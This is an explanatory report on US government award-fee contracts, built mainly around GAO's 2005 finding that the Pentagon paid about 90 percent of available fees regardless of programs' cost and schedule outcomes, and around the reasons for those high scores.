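# Award-Fee Contracts and the Record of Fees Paid Despite Poor Performance

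## What is an award-fee contract, and who decides the fee?

An award-fee contract is a government contract in which officials decide some or all of the contractor's profit by judging the contractor's performance. The contract sets aside a sum called the fee pool. At regular intervals, typically every six months, a board of officials reviews the work and recommends how much of that period's share to pay. US agencies buy weapons, spacecraft and a wide range of services this way. From fiscal year 2004 through fiscal year 2008, they spent over $300 billion on contracts that included award fees, or 14 percent of all federal procurement dollars, according to GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2009). That total includes all spending on the contracts, not just the fees.

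Much of what the public knows about these fees comes from auditors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies' spending and programs for Congress, and an inspector general is an independent auditor within a single department. In the 2000s GAO found that agencies were paying most of the available fee whether or not programs met their goals, and people have argued since about why that happened and whether rules can prevent it. Outside procurement, anyone paying for work that is hard to measure, such as safety work at an AI laboratory, also has to choose between setting the payment by formula and relying on someone's judgment.

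### Why the government pays costs instead of a price

Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on a price, and the contractor keeps whatever it does not spend and covers any overrun. This gives the contractor a strong reason to be frugal, but it requires that the buyer can describe what it wants and the seller can estimate the cost. Neither may be possible for a satellite sensor that nobody has built. A cautious company would add a large margin to its price or not bid, and a company that bid too low might run out of money before finishing the sensor.

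A cost-reimbursement contract moves that risk to the government, which pays the contractor's allowable costs (those the rules accept as proper charges) up to an estimated ceiling. The contractor exceeds the ceiling at its own risk unless it has approval from the contracting officer, the official who signs and modifies the contract. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing, officials may use this type of contract only when they cannot define the requirement or estimate the cost well enough for a fixed price.

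President Trump made fixed-price contracts the default in an executive order of April 30, the White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), on the ground that cost reimbursement provides "little incentive to control costs". An agency head, or a political appointee to whom the head delegates the task, must now approve large contracts of other types in writing, starting at $100 million for the Pentagon and $35 million for NASA. The order exempts research and development and the pre-production development of major systems from that approval, and Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues (2026) repeated both exemptions in *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402*, which told agencies how to apply the order. Much of the work where award fees have been common falls under these exemptions. Research and development accounted for 51 percent of the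 dollars in the sample of Pentagon award-fee and incentive-fee contracts behind GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005).

### Fixed, incentive and award fees

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's costs plus a profit, called the fee. Federal law forbids setting the fee as a percentage of whatever the contractor spends, which would increase the contractor's profit with every overrun.

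The simplest lawful method is a fixed fee. Suppose the two sides expect a job to cost $200 million and agree on a fee of $12 million. The contractor then receives $12 million whether the job costs $180 million or $260 million. The contractor still has some incentive to perform, because an overrun shrinks the fee as a percentage of cost, the contractor may have to deliver the product before it collects the whole fee, and it presumably wants the next contract. But the fee is the same whether the work is excellent or merely acceptable.

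An incentive fee ties profit to a formula fixed in the contract, usually one based on cost. The parties agree on a target cost, a target fee and a share ratio, which divides each dollar of saving or overrun between them. Take the same target cost of $200 million and target fee of $12 million, and suppose the contractor's share is 20 cents on the dollar. If the job costs $190 million, the fee rises to $14 million; if it costs $220 million, the fee falls to $8 million. Cost-reimbursement contracts of this type also set a minimum and a maximum fee. With a minimum of $6 million, the fee stops falling once the cost reaches $230 million, though the government keeps paying the costs above that. Formulas can also reward early delivery or a measurable feature such as missile range or engine thrust. The contracting officer calculates the fee by comparing the result with the target, so no deliberation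 is needed.

The codified FAR text, *Subpart 16.4*, reserves award fees for work where it is "neither feasible nor effective" to devise objective targets in advance for cost, schedule and technical performance. The Code of Federal Regulations contained the same test in 2002, when many of the contracts that GAO later audited were running. The rewritten text, *FAR Overhaul*, is slightly looser and allows an award fee where the work is "too complex or uncertain" for such targets. Pentagon contracting officers have had to use the rewritten Part 16 since March 16, 2026, under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 16*.

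Officials must also expect the contract to motivate exceptional performance while leaving the government free to weigh the circumstances in which the contractor worked. They must show, in a written analysis of risks, costs and benefits, that the extra effort of monitoring and evaluation is worth it.

The best argument for award-fee contracts is that a board can weigh circumstances. A cost formula treats an overrun caused by the contractor's sloppy engineering much like one caused by late government funding, unless the parties renegotiate the target. A board can distinguish between the two, but it can also use that discretion to excuse poor work without good reason.

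In 2010, when the councils that maintain the FAR were finalizing new award-fee rules, one commenter asked them to acknowledge that an award fee can use objective measures as well as subjective ones. The councils refused, in a notice reprinted on the contracting website Wifcon, and said that whether anyone can devise objective targets is a "key tenet" in deciding whether an award fee is suitable. In practice, agencies have separated judgment from formula less strictly. The Navy's guide encouraged boards to back their judgments with objective measures wherever possible, and 14 of the 93 contracts in GAO's 2005 sample combined award fees with incentive fees. Agencies can also add an award fee to a fixed-price contract, where the price already includes a normal profit, but 94 percent of contracts using award fees in fiscal year 2008 were cost-reimbursement contracts.

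### From officials' input to the final decision

Each award-fee contract has an award-fee plan that sets the criteria, the rating scale, the length of the evaluation periods and how much of the fee pool is available in each period. The criteria typically include quality, timeliness, technical ingenuity and cost management. Officials can change the criteria and their weights from one period to the next, so a plan can emphasize design work in the first year and testing in the third.

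GAO drew on Air Force, Army and Navy guides to describe what happens when a period ends. The process has eight steps:

1. Officials who deal with the contractor give their views on its performance during the period.
2. Program staff compile the information into a briefing or summary for the evaluation board.
3. The board meets. The contractor may submit an assessment of its own work and brief the board.
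4. The board considers all the input and recommends a rating.
5. The fee-determining official, who usually sits outside the program, makes an initial decision and notifies the contracting officer.
6. The contracting officer informs the contractor, which may appeal to the fee-determining official.
7. The fee-determining official makes the final decision.
8. The contracting officer issues that decision and processes the contract modification that authorizes payment.

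The contractor therefore has two chances to make its case, once before the board settles on a recommendation and again after the first decision. The appeal in step six goes back to the person who made that decision, so it is narrower than an ordinary appeal. The regulation describes the fee determination and the method behind it as "unilateral decisions made solely at the discretion of the Government".

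On paper, the government holds nearly all the power over the fee. Board members can come from engineering, logistics, contracting, quality assurance, finance or legal offices, and from the organizations that will use the product. On major weapons programs, however, the boards generally consist of people from the program office, which runs the project. The outside check is the fee-determining official, who normally ranks above the board. This might be a program executive officer for a weapons system or a garrison commander for a base-services contract. The official usually has not observed the work closely, and so relies on the board's record and whatever the contractor has submitted.

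James Gill, an employee of the Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center who had trained contractors in the process, defended the officials who decide award fees in SpaceNews after GAO's 2005 audit. In his experience, they showed integrity and needed something like a judge's temperament to reconcile "often-contradictory input." Gill was an insider with a stake in the system and offered no data, but his account shows how much the decision depends on judgment, even with a detailed plan.

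### How much money is at stake

The best figures on typical sizes come from the same 2005 audit. GAO drew a probability sample of 93 contracts from 597 Pentagon award-fee and incentive-fee contracts that were active in fiscal years 1999 through 2003 and had at least one contract action of $10 million or more. Sixty-six of the 93 had award-fee provisions. Because these are sample estimates, the percentages that follow have margins of error of up to 12 or 13 points.

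In about 77 percent of award-fee contracts, the pool was between 7 and 15 percent of the contract's value. GAO estimated that 23 percent of contracts had a pool of 7 percent, the most common figure. Others clustered at 10 and 15 percent. Nearly all the rest had pools of 2 to 6 percent. No rule capped the pool, and one contract, for developing the Space-Based Infrared System High, a set of missile-warning satellites, had a pool of 20 percent.

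In addition to the award-fee pool, a contract may include a base fee, a fixed profit that the contractor receives whatever its score. Defense rules limited the base fee to 3 percent of contract value, although two contracts for the F/A-22 fighter had 4 percent under a special exception. GAO estimated that about 60 percent of cost-plus-award-fee contracts, which reimburse costs and add an award fee, had no base fee (95 percent confidence interval, 46 to 73 percent).

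When the base fee is zero, the government controls the contractor's whole profit through the award fee, which then has to cover both the ordinary profit any firm expects and the reward for doing better than ordinary. Gill thought it absurd to tell a contractor that satisfactory work earns nothing when the award fee is the only fee. In its comments on the audit, the Pentagon argued more mildly that some fee for satisfactory work is fair and reasonable. GAO replied that a base fee might be a better way to provide it, and cited an Army handbook under which the base fee pays for acceptable performance and compensates the contractor for its risk and investment. GAO has the stronger argument about contract design, since a separate base fee would let the score mean what the plan says it means. But Gill was describing the contracts officials had actually written, under which a board could not give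 a low score without cutting into the contractor's basic profit.

A hypothetical $200 million cost-plus-award-fee contract has no base fee and an award-fee pool of 10 percent, or $20 million. The plan divides the pool equally among ten six-month periods, so $2 million is at stake in each, and the score is the percentage of that money the contractor earns. If the fee-determining official settles on 88 out of 100, the contractor receives $1.76 million for the period and fails to earn $240,000. Each point is worth $20,000, so a ten-point cut costs the contractor $200,000, or 1 percent of its roughly $20 million in reimbursed spending per period. A score of zero would mean no profit for those six months, though the contractor would still recover its allowable costs.

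At the time of the 2005 audit, the fee-determining official could decide in step seven to use rollover, which moved unearned fee into a later period where the contractor could still earn it. The FAR now prohibits this. The councils reasoned in the 2010 notice that a second chance weakens the incentive to perform consistently throughout the contract. In the example, rolling over the unearned $240,000 would raise the next period's pool from $2 million to $2.24 million. A score of 95 would then pay $2.128 million, including $228,000 of the previously unearned fee, so the weaker half-year would cost the contractor $12,000 instead of $240,000.

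## What did auditors find at the Pentagon in 2005?

Senior Pentagon officials had doubts about the fees they paid contractors years before the audit. In 1999 an under secretary of defense wrote to the heads of the military services that contractors did not always have an incentive to focus on what the government wanted. A Pentagon team had just studied the problem, but its leader later told GAO that the effort produced no new policy, guidance or training. Other officials kept complaining that contractors collected high fees on programs that were late, over budget and in technical trouble. A Senate subcommittee then asked GAO whether award and incentive fees were producing the results the Pentagon wanted.

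*Defense Acquisitions* (GAO-06-66), a GAO audit published in December 2005, found that the Department of Defense had paid billions of dollars in award and incentive fees regardless of whether programs met their goals for cost, schedule and performance.

### How GAO built its sample

The Pentagon did not track how much it paid in award and incentive fees, so GAO compiled its list of 597 contracts from the federal procurement database. To check the database, GAO asked the Pentagon and the military services to verify 30 contracts against other records. Ten of the 30 had a wrong or missing contract type in the database, but only three of those errors would have wrongly included a contract in the study or excluded one from it.

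GAO sampled 93 of the 597 contracts. It took all 12 with more than $2 billion in award-fee and incentive-fee actions and chose the other 81 at random, which allowed it to make estimates for all 597. The 93 contracts accounted for $51.6 billion, almost a third of what the Pentagon had committed through such contracts over the five years.

Between October 2004 and April 2005, auditors gave a standard questionnaire to the officials responsible for 92 of the 93 contracts. They also collected payment records showing the fee available in each evaluation period, the fee paid, and the unearned fee that officials had moved to later periods. Sixty-three of the 66 contracts with award fees had complete records, and the data covered 572 evaluation periods. GAO counted every period since each contract began, and the oldest contracts dated from fiscal year 1991, so the payout figures go back well before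 1999.

GAO left incentive-fee payments out of the payout analysis because officials usually settle them only when a contract closes. Its percentage estimates have margins of error of up to 10 points unless it stated otherwise, and its dollar totals have margins of up to 25 percent.

### How much of the fee the Pentagon paid

GAO estimated that the Pentagon had paid 90 percent of the fee available up to that point on the median award-fee contract. Among the 63 contracts in the sample, the share paid ranged from 36 to 100 percent, and for 33 of them it was between 83 and 96 percent.

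The median share of the available fee awarded for a single evaluation period was 93 percent. GAO estimated that contractors received 70 percent or less of the available fee in 9 percent of periods, and nothing in 1 percent. The raw counts from GAO's sample were as follows.

| Share of available fee paid | Evaluation periods | Percentage of the 572 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 percent or more | 320 | 56 |
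| 81 to 90 percent | 134 | 23 |
| 71 to 80 percent | 62 | 11 |
| 70 percent or less, but not zero | 47 | 8 |
| Nothing | 9 | 2 |

GAO took this pattern as evidence that programs were reluctant to deny contractors significant amounts of fee. The high median alone does not prove this, because the Pentagon chooses its contractors, and if most of them do good work, most should earn good scores. The lack of variation is stronger evidence, because a payment meant to reward excellence should differ between excellent and adequate contractors. Just over half the contracts in the sample paid between 83 and 96 percent of the available fee. In the hypothetical $200 million contract with a $20 million fee pool, the difference between those two percentages would be $2.6 million, or 1.3 percent of the contract's value.

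The best-known number from the audit is GAO's estimate that the Pentagon had paid $8 billion in award fees on these contracts. Given the margin of error, the true total could be anywhere from about $6 billion to $10 billion. The estimate covers all award fees on all contracts in the study population, including those for programs that met or beat their goals. GAO's phrase "regardless of outcomes" meant that officials generally did not tie the fees to outcomes, not that every outcome was bad.

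GAO supported the claim in its report's title by examining what award-fee plans rewarded and looking closely at four large programs. It did not publish a comparison of fees and outcomes across all 63 contracts, which would have tested that claim most directly.

### Four troubled programs

The four programs were the Comanche reconnaissance and attack helicopter, the F/A-22 Raptor fighter, the Joint Strike Fighter (now the F-35) and the Space-Based Infrared System High missile-warning satellites. GAO compared their research and development costs and schedules with their original baselines, the official estimates against which the Pentagon measures a program. The fees below are for the prime systems contractor, the company responsible for the whole aircraft or satellite system.

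| Program | Growth in development cost | Delay | Award fee paid | Share of available fee paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche | $3.7 billion (41.2%) | 33 months | $202.5 million | 85% |
| F/A-22 | $10.2 billion (47.3%) | 27 months | $848.7 million | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | $10.1 billion (30.1%) | 11 months | $494.0 million | 100% |
| Space-Based Infrared System High | $3.7 billion (99.5%) | More than 12 months | $160.4 million | 74% |

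The fees add up to $1.7 billion. Engine makers earned another $115 million on the F/A-22, 89 percent of what was available to them, and $35.8 million on the Joint Strike Fighter, 100 percent of what was available. The satellite contractor also had separate incentive fees for cost and mission success. It had earned $3 million for mission success and could still earn more than $70 million.

The fees that contractors lost were tiny compared with the overruns. The F/A-22 contractor's 91 percent implies that it had permanently forfeited roughly $84 million, less than 1 percent of the growth in the program's development cost. The satellite contractor, which did worst of the four, had forfeited about $56 million on a program whose development cost had nearly doubled.

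Still, the table suggests that boards marked down bad programs a little rather than ignoring outcomes altogether. The program with the largest percentage cost growth had the lowest share of fee paid, and the one with the smallest growth had the highest. Among the three programs with an exact figure for delay, the longer the delay, the smaller the share. However, these are only four cases, which GAO picked for their disappointing results, and one of the percentages is peculiar for reasons explained below.

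The totals suggest something similar. The four programs had 52 percent of the available award-fee dollars in the sample but received 46 percent of the dollars paid, about a fifth less per available dollar than the other contracts. GAO did not explain whether "available" included money that officials had rolled over or reserved for later periods. If it did, some of the gap would reflect undecided fees rather than lower scores.

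### Why the Joint Strike Fighter's figure is 100 percent

The Joint Strike Fighter's contractor did not get perfect scores. GAO said plainly that the contractor had not received all the money available in each evaluation period. The 100 percent comes from the way GAO treated rollover. The formula was:

*Percentage paid = total fee paid to date ÷ (total fee pool − remaining fee pool)*

GAO counted rolled-over money as part of the remaining pool as long as the contractor could still earn it. If $100 million of fee has come up for decision, the board awards $88 million, and the fee-determining official moves the other $12 million into a later period, GAO would leave the $12 million out of the denominator. It would then divide $88 million by $88 million and get 100 percent. If the contractor had lost the $12 million for good, the denominator would be $100 million and the result would be 88 percent.

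The Joint Strike Fighter program rolled over all of the unearned fee on its development contracts into a reserve pool that officials could offer again. With complete rollover, the formula gives 100 percent for almost any score. A contractor that earned only $40 million of a $100 million pool would also come out at 100 percent, because the $60 million it missed would be removed from the denominator. The figure therefore shows that the program had not yet made the contractor forfeit any fee, but it does not measure how the boards rated the work. GAO did not publish the pool sizes needed to recover the original scores.

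GAO defended the method by arguing that a contractor that can still earn every dollar has, in effect, lost nothing. The Pentagon objected that the program office did not have to offer the reserve money to the contractor again. Both points are fair. At the time of the audit, nobody could know whether the reserve would end up as profit, so the percentage showed only what had been taken away by then.

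Later events changed how much of the money was available. Congress cut the program's budget by almost $65 million in one year because of rolled-over fees that the program office had not paid, according to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately*. On February 1, 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that he was withholding $614 million in performance fees from Lockheed Martin, the lead contractor (Miles 2010, *Gates announces joint strike fighter program shakeup*). Gates said taxpayers should not have to bear the whole burden of getting the program back on track.

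Lockheed agreed to a deferral of the $614 million, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, and its program manager said the company could still get the money if it kept costs down and met its targets in flight testing and production. GAO's formula counts fee that a company can still earn as part of the remaining pool, so the deferral may not have lowered the percentage at all.

Payouts across the whole sample were high even without this formula. About half of award-fee contracts used rollover, which raises their adjusted percentages and probably lifts the 90 percent median somewhat. But for individual periods, GAO divided the fee paid by the fee available in that period, counting any rolled-over money in both figures. A contractor that earned $88 million of an available $100 million would be recorded at 88 percent, whether or not the remaining $12 million rolled over. The median for individual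 periods was 93 percent.

### Did the contractors deserve the money?

Approving a high fee on a program that is years late is a mistake only if the contractor caused the trouble or could have prevented it. The overruns in GAO's table are for whole programs, and some may result from decisions by the government, which writes the requirements, sets the budget and approves the estimates.

Suppose the sponsors of a new aircraft tell Congress that it will cost $10 billion to develop, because Congress would reject a proposal with the realistic figure of $13 billion. The contractor then does everything well and spends $13 billion. A table like GAO's would show a 30 percent overrun, but a board judging the contractor's work could fairly give it a 95. A score of 60 would penalize the contractor for the sponsors' low estimate.

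GAO had spent years documenting how Pentagon programs began with unrealistic estimates, unstable requirements and immature technology. It wrote in the audit that both the Pentagon and its contractors affect acquisition outcomes. In April 2006 David Walker, the Comptroller General and head of GAO, told the same Senate subcommittee that the Pentagon would not approve a new program unless its cost fitted the forecast of available funds, so sponsors had reason to make it look affordable. He said programs then received money one year at a time, and officials learned to regard getting the next year's funding as success.

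Changes to the official plan, or baseline, complicate the comparison further. The F/A-22 program had replaced its baseline 14 times, and the satellite program three times. A contractor could meet the current baseline for six months while the program was billions of dollars over its original estimate. A board scoring those six months and an auditor reviewing the whole program could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making an error.

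A contractor that won the work with an optimistic bid shares the blame for the resulting overrun. GAO pointed out that competition for contracts and funding leads to underestimated costs and overpromised capabilities. An overrun from a changed requirement is different, because the government chose to ask for something new. To judge whether a particular fee was deserved, one would have to divide the overrun among these causes and compare the contractor's part with the board's reasons for its score. GAO did not publish that analysis for any of the four programs.

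The audit does not prove that boards misjudged their contractors. Federal rules justify award fees on the assumption that motivating exceptional work makes a program likelier to meet its goals. Either the contractors on these four programs did work that deserved most of the available fee, and it was not enough to bring the programs near their goals, or the scores were too generous. In both cases, the public paid a premium for excellence and got programs that fell far short. The Pentagon could reply that the programs would have gone even worse without the fee, but it had collected no data that would show this.

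Walker nearly conceded in his testimony that boards may have judged contractors accurately on the wrong thing. He said the evaluations rested on contractors' ability to "guide programs through a broken acquisition system", and he called the resulting payments wasteful because they did not depend on achieving outcomes. Coping well with late funding and shifting requirements is useful, but taxpayers may not have expected the bonus to reward it. If the boards did judge this accurately, the fault lies more with the government's criteria than with the scores.

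### The Pentagon's reply and James Gill's defense

The Pentagon did not use the argument about shared blame in its formal reply. Domenic Cipicchio, the acting head of defense procurement policy, signed a letter on December 12, 2005, that responded to GAO's seven recommendations one at a time. The department agreed with three:

- move toward award-fee criteria based on outcomes;
- issue guidance on when officials may roll over unearned fee;
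- share successful incentive strategies across the department.

The department partially agreed with the other four recommendations. It promised to study which officials should review new contracts, how to collect fee data and how to measure whether the fees worked. Its one substantive disagreement was over paying part of the award fee for satisfactory work, which it defended. GAO welcomed the studies but urged the department to use them to decide how to act, rather than whether to act. When the department raised concerns about the cost of collecting data, GAO replied that a reasonable expense was justified because the fees came to an estimated $8 billion.

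The letter contained no defense of the fee-determining officials (FDOs) and no explanation of the payments on the four programs. That bothered James Gill, who had already defended the officials in a SpaceNews article. Gill (2011) tried to make the department's case for them in *Why Didn't the DoD Defend Their FDO's Listed in GAO Report 06-66?*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. GAO had listed only programs, but Gill thought the implication about the officials was obvious.

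Gill had talked with program managers who had worked on several of the audited programs. In his account, they and GAO defined success differently. GAO measured programs against their cost, schedule and performance goals. The managers cared most about whether a system worked and met the needs of the troops who would use it, and they regarded cost growth and delay as a normal part of advanced development. They also knew how much of the trouble came from unstable funding, growing requirements and hard technical problems. Only people close to the program could see some of the contractor's difficulties, which is a reason to give them discretion over the fee.

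Gill's example was the Global Positioning System, which ran over budget and behind schedule early in its development. People doubted that engineers could build it or that the military would find it useful. Once it worked, hardly anyone remembered the overruns. He reported that many acquisition professionals expected later generations to see current programs the same way.

This is the weakest part of the paper. GPS is one exceptional success chosen after the fact, and a board scoring six months of design work cannot know whether its program will succeed as GPS did. The Comanche helicopter, which appears in GAO's table, is a counterexample. The program was canceled in 2004, after the contractor had received 85 percent of the available fee, so no helicopter was fielded to justify the payments.

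Gill was more persuasive on what the Pentagon's acquiescence implied. If the fees were wrong, he reasoned, either the services had not based their award-fee plans on outcomes, or the officials applying the plans were incompetent or negligent. He believed neither, and concluded that senior leaders had found it expedient to cut back award fees instead of defending them. By 2011, he wrote, it was difficult if not impossible to get approval for a cost-plus-award-fee contract. He recalled that earlier, when Darleen Druyun was the Air Force's principal deputy for acquisition, staff there could hardly get an acquisition plan approved without an award fee in it.

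Gill thought the retreat took a useful tool away from program managers. The fee gave the contractor's leadership regular feedback, and many of the contractor's own program managers had annual bonuses tied to the rating, so they listened. This plausibly explains why people inside programs liked the system, but Gill offered no figures showing that the attention improved the finished product.

Gill also overstated GAO's criticism of the officials. He read the audit as implying that they needed more training and oversight. GAO did recommend more review of new contracts, but it did not blame poor administration for the results, and its questionnaire indicated that evaluation-board members had received training on an estimated 88 percent of award-fee contracts. GAO mainly faulted the plans, an explanation that Gill set aside. He had been more open to it in an earlier SpaceNews article, where he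 doubted that officials had paid fees out of line with the criteria in their contracts and suggested that the government needed to write better criteria.

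## Why did boards give high scores to programs in trouble?

GAO's audit described four practices that kept payments high. Boards scored how contractors behaved instead of what they delivered, plans paid generously for satisfactory work, officials gave contractors another chance to earn fee they had missed, and many boards started from the full fee and looked for reasons to deduct. The second and third practices don't raise a contractor's score, but they increase the fee it collects for a mediocre one.

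### Judging conduct instead of results

On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half of the award fee, or $28 million, depended on how the contractor managed the work. The criteria included how responsive the company was to its government customers, the quality and accuracy of its contract proposals, and whether it submitted required data on time. None of these measured the ship's cost, schedule or performance, so a contractor could score well on all of them even if the ship was late and over budget.

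Boards had some excuse for judging contractors on their conduct. A major weapon system often takes a decade or more to develop, and for the first years the contractor delivers drawings and design packages. Gill argued in SpaceNews that many program managers did not learn of major problems until the contractor had to produce a prototype or other hardware. He added that program offices had shrunk and lost their tools for measuring performance. Much of their information came through the contractor's own management system, and he thought it was often too optimistic. A board could therefore, in good faith, give a score of 95 to a contractor whose design later failed.

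GAO partly agreed. Quarterly reviews worked well on three contracts for renovating the Pentagon, where officials could easily see short-term progress, but GAO doubted that officials would learn much from even semiannual reviews of a long development effort. It preferred to tie fees to events, and it found two notable attempts to do so, both at the Missile Defense Agency.

The Airborne Laser was a missile-defense weapon carried on an aircraft. Its contractor had received 95 percent of the available award fee despite repeated cost increases and delays. In June 2002 officials rewrote the award-fee plan to focus on a successful demonstration of the system by December 2004. The contractor missed the date and received none of the $73.6 million available under the new plan.

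This is the best evidence that criteria mattered, because the program stayed the same while the payment fell from nearly all of the available fee to none. But it is a single case, and the contractor did not suffer much overall. In May 2004, before the deadline, the Pentagon restructured the contract again, raising its cost ceiling from about $2 billion to $3.6 billion and extending it by more than three years.

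The agency's other attempt was a smaller change to the contract for the Terminal High Altitude Area Defense system, a ground-based missile interceptor. Officials added a $50 million pool for successful flight tests. Each success in the first two tests would earn the contractor $25 million, and each miss would require it to credit the government $15 million. The contract still had more than $524 million in fee based on officials' judgment, so less than a tenth of the total fee depended on test results.

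In his 2006 Senate testimony, Walker gave a less charitable explanation for vague criteria. He said that programs often started without the knowledge needed to set realistic cost and schedule goals, and that award fees let officials evaluate contractors subjectively instead. If he was right, rewriting the criteria would not be enough, because officials who doubt their own cost estimate have good reason not to tie a contractor's profit to it.

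### Paying for satisfactory work

Officials told GAO that rewarding better-than-satisfactory work was one reason for using award or incentive fees on an estimated 77 percent of contracts. Rewarding satisfactory work was a reason on only 29 percent. Yet according to GAO, about half of the contracts allowed the contractor to receive 70 percent or more of the available fee for work that the contract's fee plan described as "acceptable, average, expected, good, or satisfactory".

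Under some plans, a contractor could get one of these ratings without meeting all of the contract's minimum requirements. Others paid part of the fee for work rated marginal, one level lower. Six of the eight fixed-price contracts with award fees paid half or more of the available fee for satisfactory performance, although their prices already included a normal profit. That conflicted with advice from the Air Force's own buyers of fixed-price services. Air Force Materiel Command's *Lessons Learned* told staff to deduct from the price for work below satisfactory and to use the award fee for work above it.

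The labels also varied so much that they were hard to compare. Fifty-three contracts in the sample paid a fee for this middle level of performance, and they used 40 different fee ranges.

If satisfactory work earns 70 percent of the available fee, only 30 percent is left to reward anything better. In the hypothetical contract with $2 million of fee available every six months, that is $600,000, or 3 percent of the roughly $20 million the contractor spends in the period. The contractor would have to decide whether $600,000 justified the extra effort of doing excellent work.

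Generous plans help explain why so few contractors received a small share of the fee, but they do not explain the 93 percent that GAO found for the median evaluation period. GAO estimated that only about one contract in twenty allowed 90 percent or more of the fee for satisfactory work, so in a typical period the board must have rated the contractor above satisfactory.

Gill defended the plans by predicting that if officials refused to pay for satisfactory work, contractors would file many lawsuits and win most of them, because the plans promised money for meeting the satisfactory criteria. He was probably right about existing contracts, but GAO was asking the Pentagon to change the terms of new ones.

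### Second chances at the same money

An estimated 52 percent of Pentagon award-fee contracts used rollover (95 percent confidence interval, 40 to 64 percent). On those contracts, officials rolled over unearned fees in 42 percent of evaluation periods, moving an average of 86 percent of the unearned amount. In about half of the periods with rollover, they moved at least 99 percent.

GAO estimated that officials had rolled over $669 million in all. On the 32 contracts in its sample that used the practice, they rolled over almost $500 million, an average of 51 percent of the unearned fee. Contractors could therefore still earn roughly half of the money that boards appeared to withhold on these contracts.

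In the previous three years, the Army, Navy and Air Force had all issued guidance to use rollover rarely. Program officials reasonably valued it as leverage, since a contractor that has already lost much of its fee has less to gain from improving, and a new sum attached to an urgent problem might get its attention. Gill also saw rollover as a way to motivate contractors to give the government what it wanted.

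Officials on the Joint Strike Fighter program used that leverage by offering money from a reserve pool of unearned fee for goals that the award-fee plan did not cover, such as tracking awards to small businesses and communicating better with partner countries. The program also offered reserve money for controlling costs, which the regular plan already rewarded. A contractor could lose fee for poor cost control and then get another chance to earn the same money by controlling costs. If it fell short again, the money went back into the pool. The Department of Defense (2006) responded to the audit by making rollover the exception and letting contractors re-earn only part of the money.

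Officials sometimes gave second chances on formula-based fees too, by changing the terms. The contractor on an Army project to destroy chemical weapons missed the third of four milestones that carried an incentive fee. The program then moved the deadline back 14 months and offered the contractor 80 percent of the fee for meeting it.

The hypothetical contract shows how rollover combines with generous pay for satisfactory work:

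1. The board rates the contractor's half-year satisfactory, and the plan pays 70 percent of the $2 million, or $1.4 million.
2. The fee-determining official rolls over 86 percent of the remaining $600,000, or $516,000.
3. In a later period, the contractor earns 93 percent of the rolled-over money, or about $480,000.

The contractor receives about $1.88 million, or 94 percent of the original $2 million. Its satisfactory half-year earned it $120,000 less than a perfect one would have, a difference equal to 0.6 percent of what it spent in the period. Someone who saw only the final payment could not tell this contractor from one that scored 94 the first time. GAO's figures of 86 and 93 percent come from different groups of evaluation periods, so the example illustrates the mechanism and does not estimate what a typical contractor received.

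### Starting from the full fee

GAO reported that many board members and fee-determining officials started at 100 and subtracted points for problems. Under this method, an area with no evidence earns full marks. A board that starts from zero and makes the contractor earn each point can reach a lower score from the same evidence, because an area with no evidence earns nothing.

The evidence for this is thinner than GAO's summary suggests. GAO relied on *Analysis of Air Force Award Fee and Award Term Contract Implementation* (Snyder 2001), a research paper that an Air Force major wrote at the service's staff college. Snyder interviewed 11 contracting officers, four fee-determining officials and eight people from companies with award-fee contracts, and promised them anonymity. When he asked the government officials whether boards and fee-determining officials worked up from zero or down from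 100, the typical contracting officer answered, "Are you asking what we should do, or what we actually do?"

The contracting officers believed that fee-determining officials wanted to give the maximum fee and then found reasons to deduct from it. The fee-determining officials generally told Snyder that they started from the board's recommendation, though one indicated that he focused on the negatives. Most of this evidence is one group of officials' opinion of another. Snyder also studied only fixed-price contracts, mostly for services and maintenance, and warned against applying the results to other types of contract. The four troubled programs in GAO's table were weapons in development, which is very different work.

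Other evidence points the same way. In 1993, an Air Force logistics agency reviewed award fees on base-level contracts and criticized officials for "looking for reasons not to pay the contractor the entire award fee amount". The Army now has a rule, *Cost-plus-award-fee contracts*, under which a contractor starts each evaluation period with zero percent of the fee and has to earn it, which suggests that not every board already worked this way.

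Snyder's interviews with companies suggest how the habit of giving high scores could sustain itself. His industry respondents put their average Air Force award fee at 88 to 90 percent. They tracked each agency's history and counted on part of the fee when they prepared bids, which let them propose a lower profit and win the work. They considered the risk moderate at most, because no agency had ever denied them a substantial part of the fee.

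Once a company has bid with little profit, a score of 60 takes away profit it needs. The contracting officers thought that fee-determining officials wanted contractors to stay "healthy" and would take this need into account. The fee-determining officials denied it and told Snyder that they usually did not know the profit in the original bid. If the contracting officers were right, high scores encouraged bids with little profit, and those bids made low scores harder to give.

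Most of the industry respondents also admitted doing extra work to keep the board and the fee-determining official happy, including tasks they would otherwise have charged for. In 1991, Air Force auditors found that officials at four locations had paid award fees for voluntary work that neither the contract nor the award-fee criteria required. One janitorial contractor earned fees by working on extra days and cleaning buildings that the contract did not cover. Such a contractor is pleasant to work with, and a board that scores responsiveness will tend to score it highly.

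### Could better training have fixed it?

Perhaps boards gave high scores because nobody had taught them how to evaluate a contractor. GAO considered this and concluded that officials' answers to its questionnaire "seem to rule out" poor administration as a cause. Nearly every contract had the right procedures in place:

| Officials' answers to GAO's questionnaire | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Contract had designated monitors for the areas in the award-fee plan | 91% |
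| Performance monitors had received training | 85% |
| Evaluation boards met as planned | 86% |
| Rating descriptions were detailed enough to distinguish the categories | 95% |
| Contracting officer on an award-fee contract considered the training adequate | 79% |
| Officials considered the guidance adequate (award-fee and incentive-fee contracts) | 94% |

These figures make it hard to blame missing procedures for high payouts across the Pentagon. But the officials who answered were describing their own work on contracts they were responsible for. A board can also meet on schedule, with trained members and a clear rating scale, and still give a score that its evidence does not support.

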